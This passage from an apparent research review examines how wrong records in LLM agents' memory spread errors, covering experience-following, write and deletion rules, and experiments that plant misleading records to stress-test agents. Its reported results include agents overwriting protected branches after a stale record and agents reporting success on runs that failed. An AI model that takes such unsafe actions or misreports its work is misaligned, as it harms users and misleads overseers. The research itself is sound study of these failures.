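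The study is stronger evidence against crowding as a general warning sign of decline than against crowding as a cause of it. For any one measure of crowding, the main analysis could locate changes in both accuracy and crowding in at most 18 runs, and in only seven for average similarity.

### Following a wrong lesson

After excluding the other causes, a researcher still has to show that a particular wrong record changed the result. Zhang and colleagues did this in WebShop for the last of eight workflows that AWM had generated from 128 successful shopping sessions. The workflow was to go to the next page of results if nothing matched, and to continue until something suitable appeared. It had no rule for when to stop or how to recognize a suitable product.

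Removing that workflow raised GPT-5.4-mini's successes from 7 to 14 out of 50 and GPT-5-mini's from 18 to 23. Both agents also turned pages less than half as often. Each condition had only one run, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the change in behavior matches the content of the lesson. Prompt length is unlikely to explain the improvement because the other seven workflows stayed in place.

An automated search for better instructions also suggests that errors in the store caused some of the decline. It found a prompt that raised accuracy with a damaged ARC-AGI Stream store from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt told the model to work out the rule from the puzzle's examples first and treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint. If the store had only lost useful information, this warning should not have helped much. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report the prompt's accuracy with an empty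 store, and advice to study the examples first could help even without memory.

A stricter control replaces the suspect record with a corrected version of similar length on the same subject. This keeps the size of the store, the length of the prompt and the mix of task types almost unchanged, so any difference in output is much easier to attribute to the error.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding control |
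|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as the prompt grows, or drops suddenly to zero | Prompt length or the model's input limit | Replace the records with neutral text of the same length, and log rejected prompts |
| Useful advice disappears although the store is no larger | Lossy rewriting | Write lessons from the same episodes in one pass, or allow adding and deleting but not rewriting |
| Accuracy falls on some task types after lessons from others enter the store | Interference | Keep a separate store for each task type and rerun the same tasks |
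| The right record is in the store but not in the prompt | Poor retrieval from a crowded store | Put the right record into the prompt by hand |
| Wrong outputs match a particular wrong record | Copied error | Replace that record with a corrected version of similar length |

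## Whether agents copy the records they retrieve

A wrong record in the prompt does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output usually resembles the stored output too, a tendency they call experience-following. If agents are copying, their later work will improve or worsen with the quality of the records they retrieve. The study's accuracy results are good evidence that bad records cause later errors, but its similarity results are much weaker evidence of copying.

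The study first appeared in May 2025, and some of its results had changed considerably by the time it was formally published in July 2026. Ida (2026) lists the revised scores in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group.

### The agents

The study began with three agents that do realistic work. The final version adds RegAgent, an artificial agent whose correct answers the researchers can calculate exactly. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

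| Agent | Task | What it stores | Records in the prompt | An output is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Answer questions about hospital records | Code | 4 | The answer matches exactly |
| AgentDriver | Plan a car's path for the next three seconds | A path | 1 | It is less than 2.5 metres from the human driver's path, on average |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify a network attack from traffic statistics | Reasoning and a label | 3 | It contains the right label |
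| RegAgent | Predict the value of a hidden linear function | A number | 6 | The error is at most 1 |

### How the similarity scores work

For each task, Xiong and colleagues calculate an input similarity, which compares the new task with the task in the retrieved record, and an output similarity, which compares the new output with the stored one. Each agent needs its own formulas:

- **Health records:** input similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two questions. Output similarity comes from a program that detects plagiarism in Python code. Of the four records in the prompt, only the one with the most similar question counts, so the score can miss code that the agent copied from the other three.
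- **Driving:** input similarity falls exponentially with the distance between two lists of numbers that describe the car's state, goal and recent path. Output similarity is exp(−d²), where d² is the sum of the squared differences between two planned paths. This is a demanding measure. If two six-point paths are half a metre apart at every point, d² is 1.5 and the similarity is only 0.22, although either path could pass as correct.
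- **Network intrusion:** input similarity averages a comparison of each traffic feature, such as packet rate or duration. Output similarity compares the embeddings of the two answers.

Two formulas in the earlier version's appendix don't match the rest of the paper, which treats both as measures of similarity to a retrieved record. The output formula for driving compares the agent's path with the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of copying. The feature formula for intrusion gives 0 for identical inputs, so it measures difference. These are probably writing errors, but anyone repeating the study would need to check the code.

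The two similarities were closely related under every write rule that added records, but only weakly related when the store was fixed. Ida interprets this as a sign that an agent with a fixed store often finds no close match and has to rely on its own reasoning. The relationship was stronger when a language model judge decided what to store. Ida wonders whether this reflects a loop in which the judge approves the kind of output that language models tend to rate highly, the agent imitates it, and the judge approves the imitation.

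### Why similar outputs don't prove copying

Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so similar outputs don't prove that an agent copied the records it retrieved. In RegAgent, the correct answer for an input x is w·x, where w is a fixed vector of weights. The correct answers for inputs x and x′ differ by w·(x − x′), whose size can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the inputs. An agent that had no memory and calculated every answer perfectly would therefore still appear to be following its experience.

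The realistic agents have the same problem. The code that counts patients who took aspirin is almost identical to the code that counts patients who took ibuprofen. A car moving at a steady speed on an empty road needs nearly the same path each time.

A model's outputs tend to resemble each other even when the earlier ones are not in its input, and this can add to the resemblance. The driving agent starts with records of human driving, but as the stream goes on, more and more of its records contain paths that the model planned. This may partly explain why the relationship was weak with a fixed store.

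Another difficulty is that the earlier version plots cumulative averages for driving and intrusion. Suppose that input similarity averages 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in four successive blocks of tasks, because a larger store offers closer matches. Output similarity averages 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over the same blocks, perhaps because more of the records come from the same model. The cumulative averages are then 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 for inputs and 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 for outputs. Plotted against each other, they form a straight line, even if closer records made no difference to the outputs within any block. Any two quantities that rise steadily along the stream will do this, so thousands of tasks may provide little more evidence than a single shared trend.

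### The missing comparison

A direct test of copying also requires measuring how similar the output is to the same record when the agent has not seen that record. Xiong and colleagues do not report this measurement.

copying effect = similarity to the record when shown − similarity to the same record when not shown

These invented results show why it matters:

| Similarity of the two tasks | Record shown | Same record not shown | Copying effect |
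|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With the records in the prompt, output similarity rises by 0.45 from the first row to the last. Of that rise, 0.30 would occur without any copying because the tasks are also more alike, leaving 0.15 to be explained by experience-following.

A researcher who has already done a memory-off run can test for copying without further calls to the model, by comparing each task's output from that run with the record that the agent retrieved for the same task in the memory-on run. A better version of the test replaces the record with another correct example of a similar task, because almost any example can lead a model to adopt its layout, which would register as copying. Either way, the analysis should use individual tasks, not cumulative averages.

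The memory is meant to give agents good examples to follow, so even a clear copying effect would not show that copying is harmful. A stricter test of the harm is to change one record and check whether the output changes with it.

### What happens under different write rules

The accuracy results don't use similarity scores, so neither objection affects them. Xiong and colleagues started each agent with a small store of correct records and compared several ways of adding to it. One rule added nothing and another added every output. Three more used language models as judges: GPT-4o-mini, the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and a copy of GPT-4.1-mini that they had trained on 300 labeled examples. A strict rule, standing in for a careful human reviewer, checked each output against the correct answer. (For RegAgent, they simulated the three judges by accepting errors of up to 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2,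 compared with 1.0 for the strict rule.)

These are the percentages of correct outputs in the final version:

| Write rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion | RegAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.75 | 40.11 | 71.50 | 67.53 |
| Add everything | 13.05 | 32.32 | 59.90 | 55.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 26.19 | 36.92 | 74.00 | 63.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 32.21 | 40.01 | 68.80 | 65.78 |
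| Trained judge | 34.66 | 47.37 | 79.50 | 67.35 |
| Strict | 38.50 | 51.00 | 85.40 | 70.95 |

Adding everything was the worst choice for all four agents, and the strict rule was the best. But on the intrusion task, using the stronger judge, GPT-4.1-mini, led to a lower score than using GPT-4o-mini or adding nothing.

The health-records figures barely changed between versions. The first version reported 16.89% for adding nothing, 13.04% for adding everything, 31.35% with its only model judge and 38.89% with the strict rule. The intrusion results changed much more. The earlier scores were 60.67% with the model judge and 63.33% with the strict rule, less than 3 points apart. These earlier intrusion percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks in a stream of 1,200, and the final ones to a stream of 1,000, so the team seems to have rerun the experiment on a different set of tasks. The evidence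 that strict filtering helps greatly on intrusion therefore comes from the newer experiment.

The health-records agent also shows that a store can be useful even when most of its records are wrong. In the strict run, the store grew from 100 records to 1,012 at an accuracy of about 39%, which implies a stream of roughly 2,350 tasks. The earlier version used a weaker judge, the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. With that judge, the agent added 1,781 records but answered only about 735 questions correctly. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, nearly 60% of the added records were wrong. Yet the agent scored almost twice as high as it did with a fixed store of 100 correct records.

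One likely reason is that a larger store contains closer matches. Another is that code with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. If a program finds the correct tables and makes one mistake in a date filter, a later agent can learn more from it than from a flawless program for an unrelated task. Counting such a record as "wrong" exaggerates the harm it can do.

Size alone doesn't explain the advantage of good records. When the researchers capped the health-records store at its original size of 100 entries and replaced less useful records with new ones, the agent still did better than with the fixed store. In the earlier version, the driving stores were almost the same size under the model judge (1,161 records) and the strict rule (1,178 records), but the agent succeeded on 37% of tasks with the first and 51% with the second.

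### Replacing stored outputs with correct ones

The write rules change both which records the agent finds and how accurate they are, but the study has a control that isolates accuracy. For each task in the driving stream, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones before the agent planned its path. Both versions showed the agent examples from the same earlier scenes, so neither search quality nor the number of records in the prompt could explain a difference between them.

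The error-free version led from the start under every write rule. Its lead widened when the agent stored everything or used the model judge. With the strict rule, the lead shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent with its own paths moved ahead.

Once the stored paths were correct, storing everything worked about as well as storing only what the judge approved. This is much stronger evidence of error propagation than the similarity plots. It also helps to rule out crowding, because if the extra records had done harm mainly by pushing better matches out of the search results, correcting their paths would not have removed that harm.

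Compounding is a plausible explanation for the widening gap, but the gap could widen even if the stored paths got no worse. As the store grows, the agent finds closer matches, and if it follows closer matches more faithfully, the same error in a record will have a larger effect. Plotting the average error of the retrieved paths against position in the stream would help to separate these explanations, because that error should also grow if compounding is responsible.

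### Why the agent's own records overtook the correct ones

An agent could do better with its own paths than with correct ones because, as Ida points out, the correct path is just what a human driver happened to do and may not be the best possible path. RegAgent, whose correct answers are exact, never overtook its error-free version.

This can be only part of the explanation, because the test scores the agent on how close it stays to the human path, so a better way to drive doesn't raise the score unless the human drove that way too. But the agent's path could still be a better example than the human's for the next scene. Suppose a human path has a part that anyone could predict from the scene and a part peculiar to that driver on that day. An agent that copies the human path copies both parts. If the peculiar parts are independent and have variance s², copying a human path into an otherwise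 identical scene gives an average squared error of 2s², because the old driver's peculiarities and the new driver's both count as errors. If the agent's stored path differs from the predictable part with variance m², copying that path gives an error of s² + m², which is smaller whenever m² is smaller than s².

The strict rule would help by discarding paths that are far from the human one. In RegAgent, s² is zero, so no other answer can score better than the correct one. This explanation is a conjecture, but it can be tested. If it is right, averaging several human paths from similar scenes should produce better examples than the individual paths.

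The result also calls for some caution because the agent moved ahead only around the end of the main driving test, which had 2,000 tasks according to the appendix. In a version that also deleted unhelpful records, the agent moved ahead after about 1,000 tasks and by a larger margin, which makes it less likely that the late lead was due to chance.

This result means that the error-free control isn't an upper limit. The gap combines the harm from the agent's wrong outputs with any benefit from its acceptable ones, and the two could cancel out, leaving a gap of zero. A cleaner control would correct only the wrong outputs.

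### Starting with damaged records

In another test of the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues added random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 5 to every path in the initial store, and allowed no new records. If the noise was applied separately to each coordinate, it moved a typical point by about 2.8 metres, more than the 2.5-metre limit for a correct path. They report that performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

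Because the store was fixed, the result is evidence that errors propagate, but not that they compound. The speed of the drop is not very informative, because a fixed store is as damaged on the first task as on the five-hundredth. Any change during the run must come from the tasks or from the average settling as results accumulate. The useful comparison is between the final levels with clean and damaged stores. The test is also severe, since an agent rarely gets every record wrong. Its real mistakes, however, may look more convincing than random noise.

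### Deleting records after later failures

If agents follow their records, the results of later tasks should indicate which records are worth keeping. Xiong and colleagues call these results "free quality labels", because someone or something is already evaluating the tasks. They tested three ways to delete records:

- **Periodic deletion** removes records that the agent has seldom retrieved during a set period. For the health-records agent, this means not once in 200 tasks.
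- **History-based deletion** waits until the agent has retrieved a record several times, then removes it if the tasks that used it went badly on average.
- **Combined deletion** removes a record that fails either test. (The formula in the earlier version requires it to fail both, but that would leave more records than either rule alone, and the combined rule left fewer. Ida also describes it as either.)

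With the strict rule deciding which outputs entered the store and how later tasks had gone, these were the final scores, in percent:

| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion | RegAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.67 | 51.00 | 85.40 | 70.95 |
| Periodic | 38.59 | 50.94 | 80.80 | 67.65 |
| History-based | 42.06 | 51.81 | 89.60 | 69.80 |
| Combined | 42.34 | 49.97 | 85.50 | 66.58 |

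History-based deletion raised the scores of the three realistic agents by between 0.8 and 4.2 points and lowered RegAgent's by just over 1. Scores can easily shift by a few points by chance, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Deletion more clearly saved space. In the earlier version, combined deletion reduced the health-records store from 1,012 records to 248 without lowering accuracy. Rearranging the health and driving streams into three consecutive groups of tasks made little difference to the overall results.

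The success rate of the tasks that used a record is an imperfect measure of the record's value, because it also depends on how difficult those tasks were. The health-records agent kept a frequently used record only if more than 70% of the tasks that used it succeeded. If a record had no effect and its tasks succeeded at the agent's overall rate of about 42%, it would have only about a one in 20 chance of passing this test after six uses. The rule therefore tends to keep records from easy types of task and delete records from hard ones, including some that may have helped. Knowing whether a record helped requires results for the same tasks without it.

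History-based deletion can also reduce accuracy when the judge is weak. In the earlier version, using it with the model judge lowered driving accuracy from 37.04% to 34.02% and intrusion accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, although it raised health-records accuracy by 0.7 points. Xiong and colleagues explain that a poor judge can mislabel successes as failures, causing the method to delete useful records.

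The size of the intrusion store shows how badly this judge did. The store ended with 1,115 records when deletion was on and 1,083 when it was off. Deletion can only remove records, so the judge must have approved at least 32 more answers with deletion on, even though the agent gave about 91 fewer correct answers over the 1,200 tasks. A researcher who relied on the judge's approval rate would have seen an improvement when accuracy had fallen.

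### Records that look right but don't help

Xiong and colleagues think that history-based deletion works by removing records that passed the judge and closely match later tasks but are poor guides to them. They call this problem misaligned experience replay. Similarly, Luo and colleagues say that even a stored episode that someone has corrected can cause errors when the context changes slightly, unless a model has drawn a more general lesson from it.

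To look for such records, the researchers took the retrieved record most similar to each output and checked whether the agent eventually deleted it. The deleted records matched their tasks about as well as the surviving ones, but the agent's outputs resembled them less. This analysis uses individual tasks, so it avoids the problem with cumulative averages.

However, the low resemblance may be a result of failure rather than its cause. The strict rule admits only correct outputs, and the agent deletes a record when the tasks that used it usually fail. Failed outputs will tend to resemble a correct record less than successful ones do, so deleted records would show low output similarity even if they had no influence on the agent. The pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also appear if those tasks were hard. Ida adds that the study can't separate failures of search from failures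 in how the agent uses a record, and that a better search might avoid some of these mismatches.

### Results with stronger models

Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving experiment with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same general trends. But they used only a fixed store and stores built with the strict rule, with and without deletion, so this tests only whether stronger models benefit from good records. Testing whether they follow bad ones would require the rule that stores everything or a deliberately damaged store.

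Later work shows that more recent models can sometimes follow a bad record. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed the false lesson about frames, and two smaller models followed the page-turning workflow. These cases are better evidence that an agent follows its records than a similarity score is, because the researchers compared the agent's behavior with and without the lesson.

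Following a record can also limit the solutions an agent tries. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that memory helps agents that improve a single solution step by step, partly because they avoid repeating mistakes. For agents that explore many branches, memory makes the work more stable but can narrow the search too early and lead to a worse final result. This narrowing is consistent with agents staying close to their stored records, although it could have other causes.

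However, agents don't always follow the records they retrieve. The coding agents in *Delivered, Not Used* almost never failed because of a harmful record. Instructions may also matter. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint, its accuracy with a damaged store rose. The strength of experience-following may therefore vary with the model, the task and the prompt's wording, so a figure from GPT-4o-mini is a poor basis for predicting how far errors will spread in a newer agent.

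## Changing one record to test its effect

To test the effect of a single record, a researcher saves the agent's situation just before a task, including its files and the records that the search returned. The agent then does the task with three versions of the record in question:

- **Correct:** the record contains the true information.
- **Wrong:** the record is the same except for one false detail.
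- **Removed:** the record is missing.

The total harm from the false content is the agent's performance with the correct record minus its performance with the wrong one. Part of that harm is the loss of useful information, which is performance with the correct record minus performance with the record removed. The rest is performance with the record removed minus performance with the wrong record. If this last difference is positive, the agent would be better off without the wrong record, by that amount.

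Suppose that 100 invented tasks give these results:

| Correct record | Record removed | Wrong record | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 42 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent solves 77 tasks with the correct record, 61 with no record and 49 with the wrong one. Counting the tasks that flip between each pair of conditions gives more detail:

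| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record to wrong record | 35 | 7 | −28 |
| Correct record to no record | 20 | 4 | −16 |
| No record to wrong record | 15 | 3 | −12 |

The agent solves 28 fewer tasks with the false detail, but deleting the record would recover only 12 of them. Making the record false causes the agent to fail 35 tasks it had previously solved, but it would also have failed 20 of those with no record. A researcher could therefore report either 35 or 15 failures from this experiment, depending on the comparison they chose.

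False information should rarely help, so most of the 7 flips from wrong to right probably happened by chance, and a similar number of the 35 may have too. Running the correct condition twice would directly measure how often flips happen by chance. If chance alone caused the flips, they would be equally likely in both directions, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur in less than 1% of experiments.

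### Choosing the comparison records

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests two ways of removing a record from agents that save notes partway through a long task. It copies each run just after the agent's prompt is cleared, then either blanks the notes or replaces them with notes of the same length from a different task. Blanking lowered success by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and swapping by 11.5. Blank notes did the most damage on shopping tasks, and mismatched notes on research tasks.

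The correct version of a record has to match the state of the environment as well as sound right. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), a record stating that a step had succeeded raised task success from 38% to 49% when the step had taken effect. When it had not, the same statement lowered success from 45% to 28%. A researcher who corrects the text of an episode but leaves the mistake in the agent's files or database has written a new false record.

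### StateWise: missing information and unsafe actions

*StateWise* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under all three conditions. The records hold facts about a project, such as whether a branch (a separate line of work on the code) is protected against overwriting. In one example, a branch has become protected but an old record still lists it as unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch.

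The test had 150 cases. In 125 of them the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 it had to recognize that it should stop. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the results were:

| | Correct record | Record removed | Wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe outcome | 80.7% | 45.3% | 38.7% |
| Required operation completed | 76.8% | 35.2% | 27.2% |
| Unsafe action | 0% | 9.3% | 42.7% |

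In whole cases, the agent succeeded on 121 with the correct record, 68 without it and 58 with the wrong one. The agent therefore had 63 fewer successes with the wrong record than with the correct one, but it had 53 fewer when the record was merely missing. The wrong and missing records differed much more in safety, with unsafe actions in 64 cases with the wrong record and 14 when the record was missing. Counting only successes would have missed most of the harm that the false content did.

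The net gain of 10 successes from removing the wrong record could be due to chance, depending on how many cases flipped in each direction.

These cases were built around records that mattered, so the results show how much damage one wrong record can do but give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. A task can also depend so heavily on a record that a wrong version does no more harm than removing it. In a separate set of 32 sequences of four tasks, the agent failed every task without memory, so a wrong record could not lower its score further.

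Peng and colleagues also use a version of the test that takes less computation while the agent is working. Before the agent acts, their system removes or changes one record at a time and prompts the agent for a new plan. If the planned operation or its target changes, the system checks whether that record is still true and corrects it if necessary. These trials don't affect the real environment, so they are safe to repeat, and some repetition is necessary because plans also vary by chance.

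When the agent started with the wrong record, this procedure raised its success rate from 38.7% to 93.3%. That is higher than the 80.7% it achieved when it started with the correct record, so some of the gain must come from something other than repairing the record, such as the extra checks.

### Showing the record early, late or throughout

A final score does not show when a record took effect. To study this in web-browsing agents, *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) paired every run with a no-memory run of the same task and varied when the record was visible. The agent saw it only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step onward.

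They divide the record's influence into three stages. Entry is whether it changes the first action it could affect, propagation is whether that change carries into later actions, and recovery is whether the agent returns to a correct course. (Propagation here happens within a single task, not across a stream.)

For a task about reviewing a product, the helpful record contained advice to open the product's page and write the review there. The wrong record contained advice to go to the account dashboard instead, and a warning that the form on the product page often failed to load. The two kinds of record had the same layout and nearly the same average length.

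On 77 tasks from WebArena, showing the wrong record at every step lowered the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B by 20.8 points. This was 2.4 times the drop from showing it once at the start, which was therefore about 9 points. Showing it late lowered the rate by about 6 points. An irrelevant record from the same website lowered it by only 2.6 points, so the extra text was not the main cause. The evidence for Gemma-4-26B is much weaker, because the wrong record lowered its success rate by 4.5 points and the irrelevant one raised it by the same amount.

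A language-model judge then checked whether each agent's first action followed the wrong advice. These are the results when the record was visible throughout, with both success rates calculated only on tasks where the agent followed it:

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
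| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents follow wrong advice about as often as weaker ones but lose more when they do. The differences are statistically clear only for the last two models. The effects are also exaggerated, because the researchers chose 77 tasks whose outcome had already changed when one of the two Qwen models saw an early record.

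A second test, MemTrapBench, has 231 tasks that each contain a tempting wrong route. With the wrong record visible throughout, success rates fell from 22.5% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 10.8% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 32.9% to 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini lost the most percentage points but the smallest share of its successes, 79% compared with 94% for Qwen3.5-27B. The stronger agents lost more points on this test mainly because they had higher success rates to begin with.

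The agents often returned to their usual behavior but still failed the task. The three open-weight models returned to actions like those in their no-memory runs at rates of 45% to 61%, yet each succeeded on only 1.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that some early mistakes, such as submitting the wrong form, cannot be undone. That is plausible, but these models also failed at least 77% of the tasks without memory, so their usual behavior would often have led to failure anyway.

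Wrong advice also does more harm when the agent can follow it. On 32 of the tasks with a prominent wrong button, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 65.6% of the time without memory and 12.5% with the wrong record. When the researchers rewrote the record to refer to buttons that were not on the page, it succeeded 40.6% of the time. An experimenter who plants wrong advice that the agent cannot follow will therefore underestimate the harm from wrong advice that it can.

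A warning to verify the advice before acting reduced the harm from wrong records by 17.2 points on the full test, but also reduced the benefit of helpful records by 11.0 points.

### Keeping the records and changing the task

The experiment can also hold the records fixed and change the task. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, several solved problems that shared a method, followed by a similar-looking problem that needed a different one. They call the resulting failures "false memory", although the stored solutions are correct for their own problems and the model's mistake is applying them to the new one.

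In one set of arithmetic problems, every stored solution doubled a total on Tuesday. The new problem also mentioned Tuesday but asked for the total without doubling. The model's response included the right answer, 61, but the model still doubled it and answered 122. In another set, the stored problems asked how many minutes were left before an arrival, and the new one asked for the travel time. The model correctly worked out 8 minutes, then continued with the stored method and answered 17.

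The model had produced the right answer in these failures, so they were not due to a lack of ability. A third example is less convincing because the only change to the problem was from "per dozen" to "for each dozen", so the stored method still applied. The model worked out the correct answer of 10, then multiplied by 12 and answered 120, which may have been an ordinary slip.

More records can strengthen the effect. On another problem from the Tuesday set, the model answered correctly with one to eight stored examples but gave twice the correct answer with 12 or more.

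The examples show that a model can work out the right answer and still follow its records, but they do not show how often this happens, particularly in larger models. Changing the task can also make it harder. The experiment therefore needs a run without records to check that the model can solve the changed task.

Tran and colleagues also try to predict these failures before the model answers. Their method, FAME, compares the model's internal state on the stored problems with its state on the new one, and measures whether the state has changed in the way the new problem requires. On three public benchmarks, FAME ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 72% to 86% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internal states.

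### Planted records and the agent's own

Researchers often write the records they test, as Chen and colleagues did for WebArena, but an agent may respond differently to a record of its own work. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made an agent's own record wrong by changing the tool that the record described, without editing the record itself.

One experiment used a small calendar, task list and mail client, each built in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one calendar called meeting participants "attendees" and the other called them "guests". In the first two groups, the agent completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on either the same version or the other one. In a third group, the agent had no earlier task. These groups correspond to the correct, wrong and removed conditions, except that every record was correct when the agent produced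 it.

When the calendar received the old field name, it returned no error and saved a meeting with no participants. When the full documentation was available, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience, so an agent that graded itself would probably store those failures as good examples.

The balance between missing and misleading information varied greatly across the experiments. The last two columns divide the total harm in percentage points:

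| Experiment | Correct | None | Wrong | Loss from missing information | Further loss from false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateWise | 80.7% | 45.3% | 38.7% | 35.3 | 6.7 |
| MemTrapBench, Qwen3.5-27B | 53.2% | 22.5% | 1.3% | 30.7 | 21.2 |
| Experience Rot, incomplete documentation | 100% | 63% | 23% | 37 | 40 |
| Experience Rot, change visible in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0 | 51 |

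In the last row, the tool's definition listed the new field or value, so the agent did not need a record. Removing the old experience would have prevented the entire loss. In StateWise, removal helped much less because the agent often needed the information.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written themselves. One version ended as soon as the tool accepted the request. The other also included a step that read back the saved result and confirmed it. The researchers measured harm as the success rate with valid experience minus the success rate with out-of-date experience:

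| Earlier task | Success when out of date | Harm | Runs that checked the saved result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 46% | 0.54 | 30% |
| Hand-written, no checking step | 58% | about 0.36 | 17% |
| Hand-written, with checking step | 88% | 0.11 | 84% |

The hand-written history with a checking step caused only about a fifth as much harm as the agent's own history. The agent copied both the outdated request and the checking step, then noticed the problem and fixed it. In a related set of runs, the agent succeeded in 94 of the 97 where it made the outdated request and then checked the result.

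Checking doesn't explain the whole difference. Removing the checking step raised the measured harm by 0.25, which leaves a difference of 0.18 between the hand-written history and the agent's own. The agent checked less often with the hand-written history than with its own, yet did better, so something else about the hand-written text must have mattered.

A planted record therefore tests the effect of everything in it, including habits the experimenter may not have meant to include. It can also exaggerate the harm of a mistaken record. The wrong review record in *The Compliance Trap* could have this effect because it warned the agent away from the correct page, which an ordinary mistaken record might not do.

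A planted record would be better if it started from the agent's own work. The researcher can let the agent produce a correct record and then change the environment, as Xu and colleagues did, or edit only one detail in a real record. If the record has to be written by hand, the researcher should report any checks or warnings it contains.

The one-fifth figure should not be used as a general correction factor, because it comes from short tasks on artificial services and is averaged over six models that behaved very differently. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result and nearly always recovered, while MiniMax-M3 never checked when it had full documentation. The earlier task was also still in the conversation. Out-of-date experience caused a loss of about 0.53 in that setting, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 when the agent kept its experience in notes or reusable scripts. Xu and colleagues did not compare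 hand-written notes with the agent's own.

### Finding harmful records by inspection

Testing three versions of every record takes many runs, so researchers sometimes read the failed runs instead and judge whether memory caused the failure. *MemDev-Bench* does this for coding agents. The agent works through earlier tasks from a software project, the researchers freeze its memory, and the agent then attempts a later task three times.

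The researchers examined failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. Across five memory systems, they attributed 115 failures to memory. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the program. In other cases, the old solution depended on assumptions that no longer held, the agent changed more than the task required, or it kept following memory despite evidence against it.

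Running the 76 tasks with five systems, three kinds of project history and three attempts each gives 3,420 runs, so the 115 failures are about 3% of the total. If the coding agent failed by chance as often as Lee and colleagues' household agent did when rerun without memory, about 330 of these runs would be ordinary failures. The coding agent may be more reliable, but the inspectors still had to separate failures caused by memory from ordinary ones.

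Inspection can also miss a record's influence. When full documentation was available in *Experience Rot*, agents with out-of-date experience repeated the old usage in 69% to 99% of their first requests, depending on the type of change. When those agents wrote text before the request, a keyword search found a reference to the earlier task only 25% of the time. An inspector who relied on the agents' explanations would have missed most of the copying, but would have found it by comparing the requests.

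Looking only at failures misses harm that the agent overcomes. *Delivered, Not Used* identified 16 attempts with a harmful use of memory, and 5 of them still passed. In one, a stored skill sent the agent to the wrong component, but the agent then found the right one and solved the problem. Memory can also help with part of a task that the agent then fails. This happened in 89 of 383 attempts with a beneficial use.

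Inspection is more useful for choosing which records to test. The 115 failures in *MemDev-Bench* provide a list of suspect records. Rerunning those tasks several times with each record corrected, and then with it removed, would show which records caused the failures.

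## Planting wrong records and following their spread

Rerunning one task with an altered record shows whether the record can cause an error, but the experiment ends before the agent stores the result. To measure how the error spreads, the experimenter plants a wrong record (a seeded error) in one copy of a run, keeps another copy clean, and runs both through the rest of the stream.

### Forking a run

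1. **Choose the error.** It could be a false value in an episode, a failed episode labeled as a success, or a false lesson, preferably made by altering one of the agent's own records.
2. **Make a matched correct version.** The two versions should have the same layout and length and differ in one detail. Check on a related task that the agent succeeds with the correct version and makes the expected mistake with the wrong one. Report how many candidates fail this check, because discarding them makes errors look more harmful.
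3. **Choose the number and the time.** One wrong record planted early is the simplest choice. Other forks can use more records or a later point in the stream.
4. **Fork the run.** Stop the agent at the chosen task, save its store and files, and make three copies. Put the wrong version in one and the correct version in the other two.
5. **Let all three continue.** They get the same remaining tasks, and each agent writes to its own store.
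6. **Compare the copies at each later task.** Log whether the wrong record is still in the store, whether the search returned it, whether the output repeats its error, and whether the output is wrong in any way. Subtract the clean rate from the seeded rate, and average over many forks.

The two clean copies will drift apart by chance, and the gap between them is the divergence to expect without any seeded error.

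A fourth copy can separate compounding from the direct effect of the seed. It starts with the wrong record, but after each task the experimenter stores the clean copy's record of that task instead of the agent's own. The seed can still cause errors in this copy, but they never enter the store. Any extra harm in the ordinary seeded copy comes from wrong outputs that the agent stored.

### One false statement, followed for 12 turns

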